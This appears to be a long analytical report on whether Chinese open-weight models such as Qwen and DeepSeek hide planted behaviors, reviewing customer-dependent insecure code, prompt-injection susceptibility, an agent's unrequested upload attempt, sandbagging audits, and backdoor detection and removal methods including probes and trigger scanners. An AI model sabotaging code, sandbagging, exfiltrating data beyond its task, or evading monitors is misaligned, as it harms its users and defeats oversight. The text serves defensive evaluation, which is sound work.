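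The reasoning that some models wrote out before answering is more informative than the rates. When asked for code for a Falun Gong organization, DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote that the group is banned in China and that it would decline. When asked for air-defense software, MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against "assistance with military or warfare activities" but still wrote the code, which called on six software components that do not exist. Booz Allen interprets this as a policy that quietly degraded the code, but it is one example, and the quoted rule names no country. A general rule against military work could also explain why MiniMax refused to check a US weapons system's code, but under such a rule it should have refused the Russian versions too.

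There is much stronger evidence that the models follow Beijing's line on political questions. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) summarizes a February 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus* that tested models from China and elsewhere on 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. Every model refused more in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models. Interpretic AI, which publishes modified versions of Qwen, later put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese and found that it censored 98 of the 113 most sensitive ones.

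### The US government's own tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluated three DeepSeek models in September 2025. It measured how well they performed, how much they cost to use, how easily outsiders could misuse them, and how far they repeated Chinese government narratives. CAISI compared them with American models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

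The most relevant result for a military user is that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions delivered through prompt injection. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details. Under a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

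These differences are much larger than any in the coding studies. They are also weaknesses that anyone can exploit, and CAISI found them with standard tests. A developer that spent less on safety training would produce the same pattern. CAISI later evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found heavy censorship in Chinese but much less in English. In 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, mainly for capability, and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier. None of these evaluations was designed to search for a hidden trigger.

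### One app, built 190 times for each customer

Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies models for organizations running open weights, tested the coding effect by repeating a single task many times (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*). Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small model, had to write a small web application with user accounts, in which each user could save a secret that nobody else should see. Only the phrase naming the customer changed. The model built 190 apps for a US defense contractor, 190 for a Chinese one, 190 for a Hong Kong democracy group, and 380 for a neutral comparison, with either no customer named or a football fan site as the customer.

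Hirundo then started each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. This is better than asking another model to grade the code, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. Hirundo counted an app as hackable if at least one attack succeeded, and separately recorded whether any logged-in user could read everybody else's secrets. The main fault was that the app checked that a user had logged in, but not that the requested secret belonged to that user.

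The table gives Hirundo's three main results in percent. The figures come from Antipov (2026), *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, a Russian account of the study. The last column shows results for a version of the model that Hirundo edited.

| What Hirundo measured | Customers compared | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable apps | US contractor / Chinese contractor | 70 / 59 | 56 / 55 |
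| Apps that leak secrets | Hong Kong group / neutral | 47 / 37 | 26 / 30 |
| Hackable apps, with an instruction to write secure code | US contractor / neutral | 74 / 59 | 49 / 48 |

Hirundo's headline figure of 19 percent is the 11-point gap in the first row divided by 59. The standard error of that gap is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 190 + 0.59 × 0.41 / 190) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 points, so the gap is about 2.3 standard errors wide. If the customer made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about once in 40 tries. That passes the usual threshold of one in 20. But Hirundo reports three gaps, and the simplest correction for making three comparisons asks for odds of one in 60, which this one misses.

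The other two gaps are also about 2.3 standard errors. Each of the three uses a separate set of apps, so together they come to roughly four standard errors, which is much more convincing than any one alone. This would be strong evidence if Hirundo had chosen these three comparisons in advance, but the choice looks a little too convenient for that. Four kinds of customer give six possible pairs, and two measures of security make 12 comparisons, even before counting the instruction to write secure code. The three that Hirundo features do not all use the same measure or the same reference customer. They also leave out the plainest comparison, which is of hackable apps for the US contractor and the neutral customer without any security instruction.

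Hirundo also chose the task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks. This doesn't undermine the calculation if the 190 apps per customer were all new, but it means the average gap over other programs is probably smaller. The study also tested only Chinese models, so it couldn't have shown whether American models write different code for American and Chinese contractors too.

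Some of the apps counted as "hackable" may be half-finished programs that no customer would accept. BaxBench's own ranking counts only apps that pass a full test of whether they work. Hirundo included every app that ran and let users log in, because this model fails the full test most of the time. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, points to the poor baseline. Because 59 percent of apps fail even for the favored customer, anyone using the model needs other security checks regardless of the prompt.

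Qwen3-Coder is the only model on which two companies found an effect in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The sizes of the effects are harder to compare because Booz Allen's 130 percent is a change in a composite score. Hirundo's closest equivalent is a 27 percent increase in hackable apps for the US contractor compared with a neutral customer, when prompts included a security instruction. As of November 1, anoni.net had found no third-party replication and no response from the Qwen team, but Antipov reports that an independent check had cast doubt on Hirundo's original conclusions.

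### What editing the weights shows

Unlike the other companies, Hirundo tried to remove the effect. It used a method it calls behavioral unlearning, which changes the weights so that the model loses a particular behavior but keeps its other abilities. Hirundo targeted the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and says it used no programming tasks and none of the customer descriptions. On its own set of 500 politically sensitive questions, the share of censored or slanted answers fell from 46.6 to 4 percent. The three gaps in the code nearly vanished or reversed.

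Luria concludes that this "proves the vulnerability is in the weights". In one sense that was never in doubt, because a model's response to its prompt always comes from its weights, and Hirundo ran the model itself, so no filter on Alibaba's servers could have affected the answers. Both a planted behavior and an accident of training would be in the weights, so this conclusion doesn't distinguish between them.

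The evidence that political alignment caused the insecure code is not strong. A gap can lose statistical significance without shrinking by a statistically significant amount. The first gap fell from 11 points to 1, but that change has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is only about 1.4 standard errors. The change in the third gap is similar. The evidence is stronger for Hong Kong, where the gap changed by about 14 points, or 2.4 standard errors.

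The edit also made the code more secure for the politically neutral customer. The share of that customer's apps with leaks fell from 37 to 30 percent, and with the security instruction, the share that were hackable fell from 59 to 48 percent. Perhaps the political training had been harming the model's code generally, or perhaps any further training of this kind would have changed how the model wrote code. Testing a third version, edited just as heavily on an unrelated subject, would help distinguish between these explanations.

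Anoni.net reports that in another comparison, in Hirundo's appendix, the edited model still wrote significantly less secure code for the US contractor than for the neutral customer. Hirundo interprets this as the effect having moved from the customer's country to the type of organization. If so, part of the original difference may have come from the words "defense contractor" and had little to do with the customer being American.

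Hirundo acknowledges in the same appendix that it can't tell whether anyone created the gap on purpose. Its main text is less careful, calling the earlier CrowdStrike and Booz Allen findings "early evidence of backdoors". CrowdStrike had suggested an accident of training, as Uren notes, and Booz Allen had said it saw no backdoors. Hirundo's business is finding and fixing such problems, so it has a commercial interest in reporting both the gap and a fix. To its credit, it published the edited model, so others can repeat the comparison.

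### The attempted upload to Beijing

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes a case from October 2026 that looks much more like espionage, in which Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to send a file from a closed test environment to a storage server in Beijing. Cohere is a Canadian company that sells AI models for private hosting, so it competes with Qwen for customers. The Qwen model had been public since August 24 and had more than three million downloads, according to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026).

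The task came from a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's job. The model had to write a rule for detecting malware that arrives through curl, a common file-transfer tool, and then runs from a temporary folder. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but it then listed the contents of the temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, read the network settings, and tried to upload a short test string to an address on Alibaba's cloud service. The test environment had no outside connection, so no data got out.

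Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that Cohere saw this behavior in fewer than one call in 100,000, and that the model wrote a normal detection rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. Even at that rate, Cohere calculated, if a company's agents take 10 million turns in a week, as many as 100 of those turns could include such a call. Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the behavior was deliberate or left over from training. Researchers who spoke to TechCrunch thought it was more likely left over from training.

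Cohere fed Alibaba's Qwen model the beginning of the model's own command and sampled hundreds of completions. According to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026), 23 to 36 percent of them targeted 169.254.169.254, an internal address from which cloud servers get their settings and, often, temporary login credentials. Amazon's and Google's cloud services use this address, and it has no connection with Beijing.

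In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point replayed the incident. It gave the model everything up to the point where the command needed a destination, and let it finish 64 times. Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the model produced 52 different destinations, including some that looked local and some that weren't valid addresses. Check Point also found that swapping the order of two tool names earlier in the text changed how often the model issued a network command.

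A spy needs stolen data to reach an address he controls, so a model that makes up a new address nearly every time would be of little use to him. The model had also tried to send a meaningless test string. It may plausibly have acted out the kind of attack it had been asked to detect, using the kind of addresses it had often seen in training. Wes points out, and Check Point acknowledges, that this evidence is only partly reassuring, because the replays start after the model had already begun to use a tool. They therefore don't show how often a fresh task leads to an unrequested upload, or why the first task did.

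The incident is still a good reason to restrict the model's network access. An agent that occasionally tries to upload things without being asked is dangerous on a machine with secrets, even if it chooses the address almost at random.

### Planting, censorship, wording or chance

Chance could account for several of the individual figures, including DeepSeek's 5 percent in the Booz Allen test and perhaps the Tibet result. It is a poor explanation for the evidence as a whole, because CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo used different methods and all found worse code for customers that Beijing has reason to dislike. But all three companies have a commercial interest in security problems, and a company that tested a Chinese model and found nothing would have had less reason to publish. The one published test that failed to find the pattern came from researchers with nothing to sell.

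The wording of the prompt has some effect on American models as well as Chinese ones. Claude's score improved when the prompt described the customer as a federal agency, perhaps because those words tend to appear near careful code. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, tested the effect of wording more broadly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. They gave the models 1,055 programming puzzles and described the developer as Brazilian, Indian or Spanish, as a woman, a man or non-binary, and as junior or senior. The 18 resulting descriptions and a neutral version produced more than 35,000 programs.

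The irrelevant details changed how often the programs worked. When the prompt described the developer, Gemini solved about 1.5 percentage points fewer puzzles on average, while GPT-OSS's accuracy improved by 3.4 to 5.7 percent. Security flaws showed no systematic pattern, but this is only weak evidence that the security effect is peculiar to Chinese models. None of the described developers was American or Chinese, none worked on anything political, and programming puzzles have no logins or stored secrets to protect. Gupta and colleagues also looked for flaws with Bandit, a scanner that reads the code without running it. Such scanners can miss many flaws. In Hirundo's tests, a different scanner, Semgrep, flagged two of 1,840 apps, whereas actual attacks broke into 1,144, according to Antipov.

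CrowdStrike favors emergent misalignment as the explanation, as an accidental side effect of censorship training. This fits the Tibet and Hong Kong results well. It also fits Hirundo's finding that removing the political alignment narrowed the gaps, though that finding may be statistically weak. It explains the result for a US defense contractor less well, although training data that portrays the American military as an enemy could have a similar effect. Kimi K2.5 is harder to reconcile with this explanation. It refused politically sensitive work, citing Chinese law, but its code was equally secure with and without a federal agency in the prompt, so censorship training evidently doesn't always affect code.

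The remaining explanation is planting, which would require the behavior to be trained in, deliberate, concealed and in the planter's interest. The effect runs in the direction one would expect from a hostile developer, and the flaws resemble honest mistakes, as good sabotage would. Almost all the other evidence is against planting. In experiments where researchers planted a simple behavior, a working trigger produced it nearly every time. Here, naming a US contractor instead of a Chinese one produced only 11 more hackable apps per hundred. Because 59 percent of the Chinese contractor's apps were also hackable, a developer trying to give Chinese companies an advantage over American ones would have left its own side badly exposed. The trigger would also be hard to conceal, since "US defense contractor" is among the first phrases a suspicious American tester would try.

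Someone planting a behavior for the long term might accept a weak effect to keep it deniable, and no test so far can rule that out. On present evidence, though, censorship training and prompt wording together explain the coding results better, with chance accounting for part of the more striking figures. The studies tried only obvious triggers, so they provide very little evidence about carefully hidden behaviors.

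A better experiment would be inexpensive. It would vary the customer's country separately from the type of organization, for example by comparing American, Chinese and Brazilian defense contractors with football clubs from the same countries, and give the same prompts to models from China and elsewhere. If an 11-point gap like Hirundo's is real, about 600 apps per customer would be enough to measure it at four standard errors. If the gap appears with the word "contractor" in every model, the wording is probably the cause. If it appears with the word "American" only in Chinese models, wording becomes a less plausible explanation, but somebody would need to see the training data to tell whether the gap was accidental or intended.

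## Whether a military user could detect or remove one

The tests of Chinese models tried only the triggers most obvious to a suspicious American. A military user who has the weights can test more thoroughly, and published methods detect many simple planted behaviors, especially a fixed phrase that produces a fixed output. These methods do much worse when the trigger is a topic or a kind of user, and none of them can show that a model has no planted behaviors. Removal is hard to confirm for the same reason, because the user would need a test that could have detected the behavior in the first place.

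### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the prompts a unit will send it, and testers try n prompts drawn at random from the same supply. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5 percent chance of a clean run is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the user can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. A headquarters that sends it 10,000 prompts a day could still get ten bad answers daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure, which is practical only if software can check the answers.

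This reasoning works for accidental faults, which turn up in testing about as often as in use. With a planted behavior, an enemy may decide when the trigger appears. If none of the test prompts contains it, the model passes however large n is. The bound still holds for prompts like the ones tested, but it doesn't apply once somebody supplies the trigger.

Even a tester who guesses the trigger has to try it repeatedly. If the trigger works only 8 percent of the time, as in the largest model that Zhan and colleagues adapted, a tester needs 36 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

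### Paired prompts

In a paired test, the tester gives a model the same task twice and changes only who is asking. CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo all worked roughly this way. The tester only needs to be able to send prompts, and the method is suited to detecting behavior aimed at a particular customer if the tester thinks to name that customer.

Without a suitable comparison, a tester can easily accuse a clean model. Lamerton and Roger wrote prompts using everything they knew about the loyalty planted in their 7-billion-weight model. These drew loyal behavior 18 percent of the time for the politician the model served, and 4 to 8 percent of the time when the researchers substituted four other politicians. In a separate set of 20 automated conversations, the smallest Qwen model looked loyal 70 percent of the time before the researchers trained it to be loyal, and 40 percent afterward.

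A tester who doesn't know the beneficiary can try a list of possible ones in different situations. Testing 200 possible beneficiaries in 50 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, takes 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a brute-force search too expensive, but a defense ministry could probably afford it for a model it wanted to use widely. It is harder to make sure the list includes the situation that triggers the behavior, and a planter who makes the behavior depend on two or three cues at once multiplies the number of situations to try.

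### Audits by people who expect something

In an audit, people or AI agents question a model freely and follow up on anything odd. In March 2025 Anthropic published a game in which four teams examined a model it had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the automated scoring of its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the hidden objective. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only chat with the model. A user of a Chinese open-weight model falls between these cases, because it has the weights but not the training data.

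Chat alone also failed to expose the model that secretly supported a politician. When Lamerton and Roger's auditors did not know whom the model served, five techniques found nothing in 30 attempts each, even when the auditors knew which situation activated the loyalty. A technique with no successes in 30 attempts could still have a true success rate of nearly 10 percent, but that would also be poor. When the auditors knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded 17 percent of the time.

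Sheshadri and colleagues automated the exercise on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat and in 58 percent with the best additional tool. On the hardest models, whose training had penalized confessions, the agent averaged 22 percent, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than about two percentage points.

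Every model tested had something to find, and the agent had this information, so these figures include no false-alarm rate. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and an agent built on a stronger model would probably do better.

One of the 14 behaviors closely resembles the military case. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, but one tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behavior in 29 of 32 runs on models with the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. The same tool might expose a coding model that sabotages American contractors, if the model invents customers who are American contractors.

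*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) measured false alarms in an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which concealed some of their abilities, and a second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two. The second team judged only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and recommended deploying one of the two that concealed abilities. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it had two right, one fewer than if it had called every model harmless.

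The first team trained two harmless models as decoys, one to overuse double negatives and the other to switch between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. The auditors found both suspicious. Five models are too few for a reliable error rate, but real Chinese models also have many odd habits, and an auditor who treats each one as evidence of sabotage will end up rejecting every model.

### Searching for the trigger

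A more direct approach is to recover the trigger from the model itself. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they built at Microsoft that relies on models' tendency to memorize training examples. The scanner gives a model only the marker that opens a user's turn and has it continue in 510 different ways. The continuations often include fragments of the training examples that taught the planted behavior.

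The scanner then collects the most frequent strings and cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs: the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less random, and its answers differ sharply from its usual ones. The scanner then checks whether any of the ten strongest candidates changes the model's behavior.

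Without being given the triggers, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 percent) that repeated a fixed sentence when triggered, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20 percent.

These are the best published results for finding an unknown trigger, but the test was easier than a real case. The last step used one measure designed for repeated answers and another for insecure code, so a slanted intelligence summary would probably go undetected unless somebody had written a measure for that too. None of the models had more than 14 billion weights, and all had learned the behavior in fine-tuning, from examples that they memorized well. However, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence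 of memorization when they tested the scanner on their own model.

Finding a trigger is easier if approximate versions of it also set off the behavior. In Microsoft's smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful answers. But whoever plants the behavior can train the model to ignore approximate triggers, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. In *Sleeper Agents*, safety training sometimes had this effect by accident.

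Knowing the payload, the bad action a model has been trained to take, gives limited help in finding its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known bad action and searched inside the model for the circumstances that would produce it. They looked for meaningful triggers, such as the year being 2028, and recovered them from toy models but not in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

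A public puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street used models closest in size to those armed forces would want. The firm planted behaviors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, and reportedly spent 20,000 hours of GPU time on the training, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. Contestants got the full weights and a service that returned the models' internal activity. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one entrant cracked some of the models by examining their internals, after prompting had failed.

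Other contestants found only false leads. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes one official trigger that its author never found. It was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, drawn with the letter O and periods. Jane Street also listed strange behaviors that it had not intended, including German text from one model. All the contestants knew that each model had a trigger, an advantage that a military tester would not have.

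### Reading internal activity

A probe is a simple formula that takes the numbers one layer of a model produces as it reads a prompt, and estimates whether the model is about to misbehave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the probes that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for Anthropic's sleeper agents. They fed the model pairs of short exchanges in which the assistant answered yes or no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Subtracting the average internal state for "no" from the average for "yes" gave a direction u. Each new prompt x then received the score

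s(x) = h(x) · u,

where h(x) is the model's internal state at the end of the prompt.

The exchanges contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior, yet the scores almost perfectly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUROC above 99 percent, which means that a random prompt with the trigger scored higher than a random prompt without it more than 99 times in 100.

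Results on other models were less uniform. TrojAI, a research program of the US intelligence community, trained probes on examples of the actual triggers in 40 language models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report an average AUROC of 0.935 in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. It was 0.998 when the planter had trained the model to produce the payload immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the payload could come at any later point. A planter who knew this would let the payload come later, to make detection harder.

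A probe is also better for monitoring a model in use than for clearing it beforehand, because it has nothing to detect until the trigger arrives. Even an excellent probe would produce mostly false alarms if triggers were rare. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless prompts, and one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, staff will investigate about 100 harmless prompts for every one with a trigger. In the UK exercise, probes gave better indications than reading transcripts, but they also responded to double negatives. The rules also barred the first team from training its models to evade probes. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier work had shown such evasion to be possible, and a state-backed developer would not be bound by the exercise's rules.

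Haselhorst and colleagues describe a way to check a suspect model's internal activity before deployment. They fine-tune a clean public model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity matches the suspect model's. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the clean model never learns the planted behavior. They then give both models 518 groups of prompts on many subjects and rank the groups by how much the models' internal activity still differs. In one suspect model, the planted behavior was triggered by users obsessed with Harry Potter, and the difference for the group of general prompts about Harry Potter was six standard deviations above the average.

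The method gave a signal on all eight models with planted behaviors, which had roughly 7 to 9 billion weights. One of them slanted its policy advice only when the user claimed to work for the federal government, which is close to what an American unit would fear. But the method only ranks groups, so it can't establish that a model has a planted behavior. Even a clean model would have a top 5 percent, about 26 groups that somebody would have to examine. The researchers also deliberately placed a few groups near the triggers, and they don't expect the method to locate a trigger that is an arbitrary string.

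Haselhorst and colleagues argue that a planter can't hide from this comparison without ruining the planted behavior, but their own figures are less reassuring. When they trained the Harry Potter model to resemble the clean one, the relevant group fell from first to 31st place, while the trigger still worked 48 percent of the time, a rate many saboteurs would accept. Among the real Chinese models in the study, politically sensitive prompts stood out clearly for Qwen2.5 but hardly at all for an early DeepSeek model, so either that model censors less or the method missed the censorship.

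### Scanning the weights alone

The scan that needs the least computing would examine the model's weights without running it. TrojAI's teams looked for statistical irregularities in the weights by comparing a suspect model with reference sets of similar ones. Reese and colleagues report that this was fast and worked best on small models, but was much less effective on large ones because the traces of a planted behavior were lost among the many other weights. A unit considering Kimi K3.1 Pro has no collection of clean Kimi models to compare it with. Working backward to the trigger was arguably the program's most successful approach, though it took far more computing.

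The final report also calls traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. Given Microsoft's results, that is too sweeping for triggers that are fixed phrases, but it seems about right for triggers that depend on a topic or the course of a conversation. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites work in which cryptographers proved that some kinds of model can be given a backdoor that no efficient test could find.

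### Why open weights help the defender

Most of the stronger methods would be impossible on a closed foreign model, which users can reach only through its developer's servers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that the company's scanner needs a model's files and so cannot examine a closed one. Probes need access to the model's internal activity, and retraining needs its weights.

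Having the weights helps testers even if they never look inside the model. The best tool in AuditBench made models continue plain text outside the usual chat format, which developers of closed models often don't allow. Tools that read the models' internals did worse overall than the best prompting tools. Being free to run any test may therefore help a military user as much as being able to inspect the model's internals.

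The developer of a closed model could also watch the tests. It might recognize a military customer's account, give that customer clean answers, and change the model after it had passed. A downloaded copy stays the same, and its developer doesn't see what the testers ask. Others can examine the same file too, as Check Point did when it replayed the upload attempt that Cohere had reported.

### Removing a planted behavior

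The easiest planted behavior to remove is one that appears in ordinary use. The two UK models that concealed abilities did so unless the prompt contained a secret signal. For one, the signal was a tool description indented by two spaces instead of four. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored full performance in both models, but examples from other tests did not. A unit worried about planted incompetence could therefore fine-tune on a few excellent examples of each task it cares about. This takes very little effort, although Taylor and colleagues warn that models built with such signals may be unusually easy to repair.

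A behavior that waits for a trigger is harder to remove because it often survives ordinary fine-tuning. One attempted remedy is targeted latent adversarial training, in which the trainer alters the model's internal activity until the model misbehaves, without needing the trigger, and then trains it to behave well despite the alteration. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this improved removal in the models tested, even though the trainers had not been told the trigger. The trainers must still specify what kind of misbehavior to provoke, which is easier for insecure code than for a subtle slant in answers about one missile.

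A military user could also try to disable the parts of the model that carry the behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, and disabling some features suppressed the switch. But the features that detected the trigger did not always control the response, so a defender could disable the wrong ones. The researchers also knew the triggers in advance. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) aims to remove unknown triggers.

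Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a planted behavior without harming normal performance is still an unsolved problem, and that defenders cannot be certain a treated model is clean. This also applies to edited models such as Hirundo's version of Qwen. A unit that finds a planted behavior should probably discard the model, since a developer who planted one may well have planted others.

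### Safeguards that don't require finding anything

Checking the model's output protects against both planted and accidental faults. Code is the easiest output to check because automated tools can test it. In the 2025 final of AIxCC, an American government competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws, the entrants found 54 of 70 known flaws (77 percent), up from 22 of 59 (37 percent) in the semifinal. They repaired 43 of the flaws in the final. Covering the final's 54 million lines of code cost $359,000 in computing and model use, or less than a cent per line.

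If a model inserts three flaws and the checker has an independent 77 percent chance of finding each, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.77³, or about 54 percent. The chance that all three get through is only about 1 percent. Someone who plants many flaws will therefore probably get some into service, but the checker will almost certainly find others, leaving evidence of the planting. Planted flaws may be harder to find than those in a competition, although newer checkers are probably better.

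A second model of different origin can check work that has no automatic test, such as a summary or a translation. If two developers planted behaviors independently, their triggers are unlikely to coincide, so an analyst can investigate where the outputs sharply disagree. Models without planted behaviors also disagree, which creates extra work. The comparison does not help if both products descend from Qwen, which their labels may not show. A unit whose trusted model is nearly as good as the Chinese one might use the trusted model instead. Checking with a second model makes most sense when the trusted model is too weak to do the job but good enough to check the result against the original documents.

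Limiting what a model can do reduces the damage from a planted behavior that testing missed. An agent that can read a folder but not change it cannot delete the files, and one that can contact only two approved addresses cannot send them anywhere else. The surrounding software should enforce these limits, because the model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. Rewriting incoming text before the model reads it can also disable a trigger that depends on exact wording, but not one that depends on the text's topic.

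These limits don't prevent slanted summaries, because the model has to be allowed to write summaries. Analysts can still compare a random sample of the summaries with their sources. If one in 100 is slanted, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one, though an analyst still has to notice the slant. Unlike test data used before deployment, this sample comes from real work, so it may include documents containing the trigger if an enemy has been supplying it.

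## Whether a rival state would plant one

Nobody has publicly shown that any state has planted a behavior in an open-weight model, so the case for concern is an argument about what a government could do and what it would gain. For a Chinese model and an American military user, the argument has six premises:

1. Beijing can get a Chinese AI firm, or somebody inside it, to cooperate and keep quiet.
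2. The behavior can be aimed at military users whom nobody can name when the model is trained.
3. It survives whatever those users do to the weights.
4. It escapes their testing.
5. Its effect is useful to China.
6. The gain exceeds the expected cost of exposure.

A successful operation needs all six conditions. Experiments suggest that a planted behavior could survive fine-tuning, especially if the planter prepares for it. Testers can find many fixed triggers but can't rule out subtler ones. An enemy could clearly benefit from flawed code or a slanted summary. Whether Beijing could secure cooperation, aim the behavior and accept the consequences depends mostly on law, politics and strategy.

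### What Chinese law requires

People who say that Beijing can make a firm cooperate usually cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Under Article 7, all organizations and citizens must "support, assist, and cooperate with" the state's intelligence work (translated by Tanner, 2017, in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*). Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. Anyone who knows of such work must keep it secret, and anyone who obstructs it risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. Tanner, a specialist in Chinese policing and security, points out that the law doesn't define intelligence work or obstruction and gives no one a right to refuse.

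The full text of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) also limits intelligence agencies. They must respect the legitimate interests of individuals and organizations, may not exceed their powers, and can face complaints if they do. Article 11 describes their work as collecting and handling information about foreign threats, which does not easily cover secretly sabotaging a product.

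Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, made a similar case to American regulators in 2018, submitting an opinion from the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun that Chinese law does not let the authorities order a manufacturer to plant backdoors. In March 2019 Premier Li Keqiang told reporters that Beijing did not ask its companies to spy on other countries and never would. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, objected that the Zhong Lun opinion's close reading of the statutes missed the point, because nothing effectively holds the state to them.

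Specialists also disagree about the law's wording. A draft from May 2017 named enterprises among those who had to help, but the final version does not. Tanner treats this as a concession, though perhaps one of little practical value to companies. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national center on China, thinks the drafters deliberately left the word "organizations" unqualified so that it would cover every kind.

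Carlsson's more important argument is that custom and the state's power over Chinese firms have made it hard for them to refuse since before 2017. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* likewise describes the law as codifying existing practice. If that is right, repealing Article 7 would change little for DeepSeek or Alibaba, and quoting it does little to strengthen the case against them.

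An intelligence service might not need the firm's agreement. Article 12 lets agencies form relationships with individuals and entrust work to them, and one engineer with access to the training data might be enough. Agencies could also reach American companies this way. NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence center, warned that Chinese security laws may compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to assist with intelligence.

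Beijing could therefore probably get somebody to cooperate. Keeping the operation secret would be harder. To make the behavior reliable, people at the developer would have to prepare the data and test the trigger on the finished model, and they would have to explain away anything odd their colleagues noticed. AI researchers also change employers often, and some move abroad.

### State money and military contacts

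The state can influence a company without a legal order. In their November 2026 report, the chairmen of the two House committees wrote that leading Chinese developers were sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Firms vary in how much they depend on the state. DeepSeek began with money from a private hedge fund, High-Flyer, while Zhipu took investments from several cities' state-owned companies and funds in March 2025. Many governments invest in their AI industries, so a public stake by itself is very weak evidence of sabotage.

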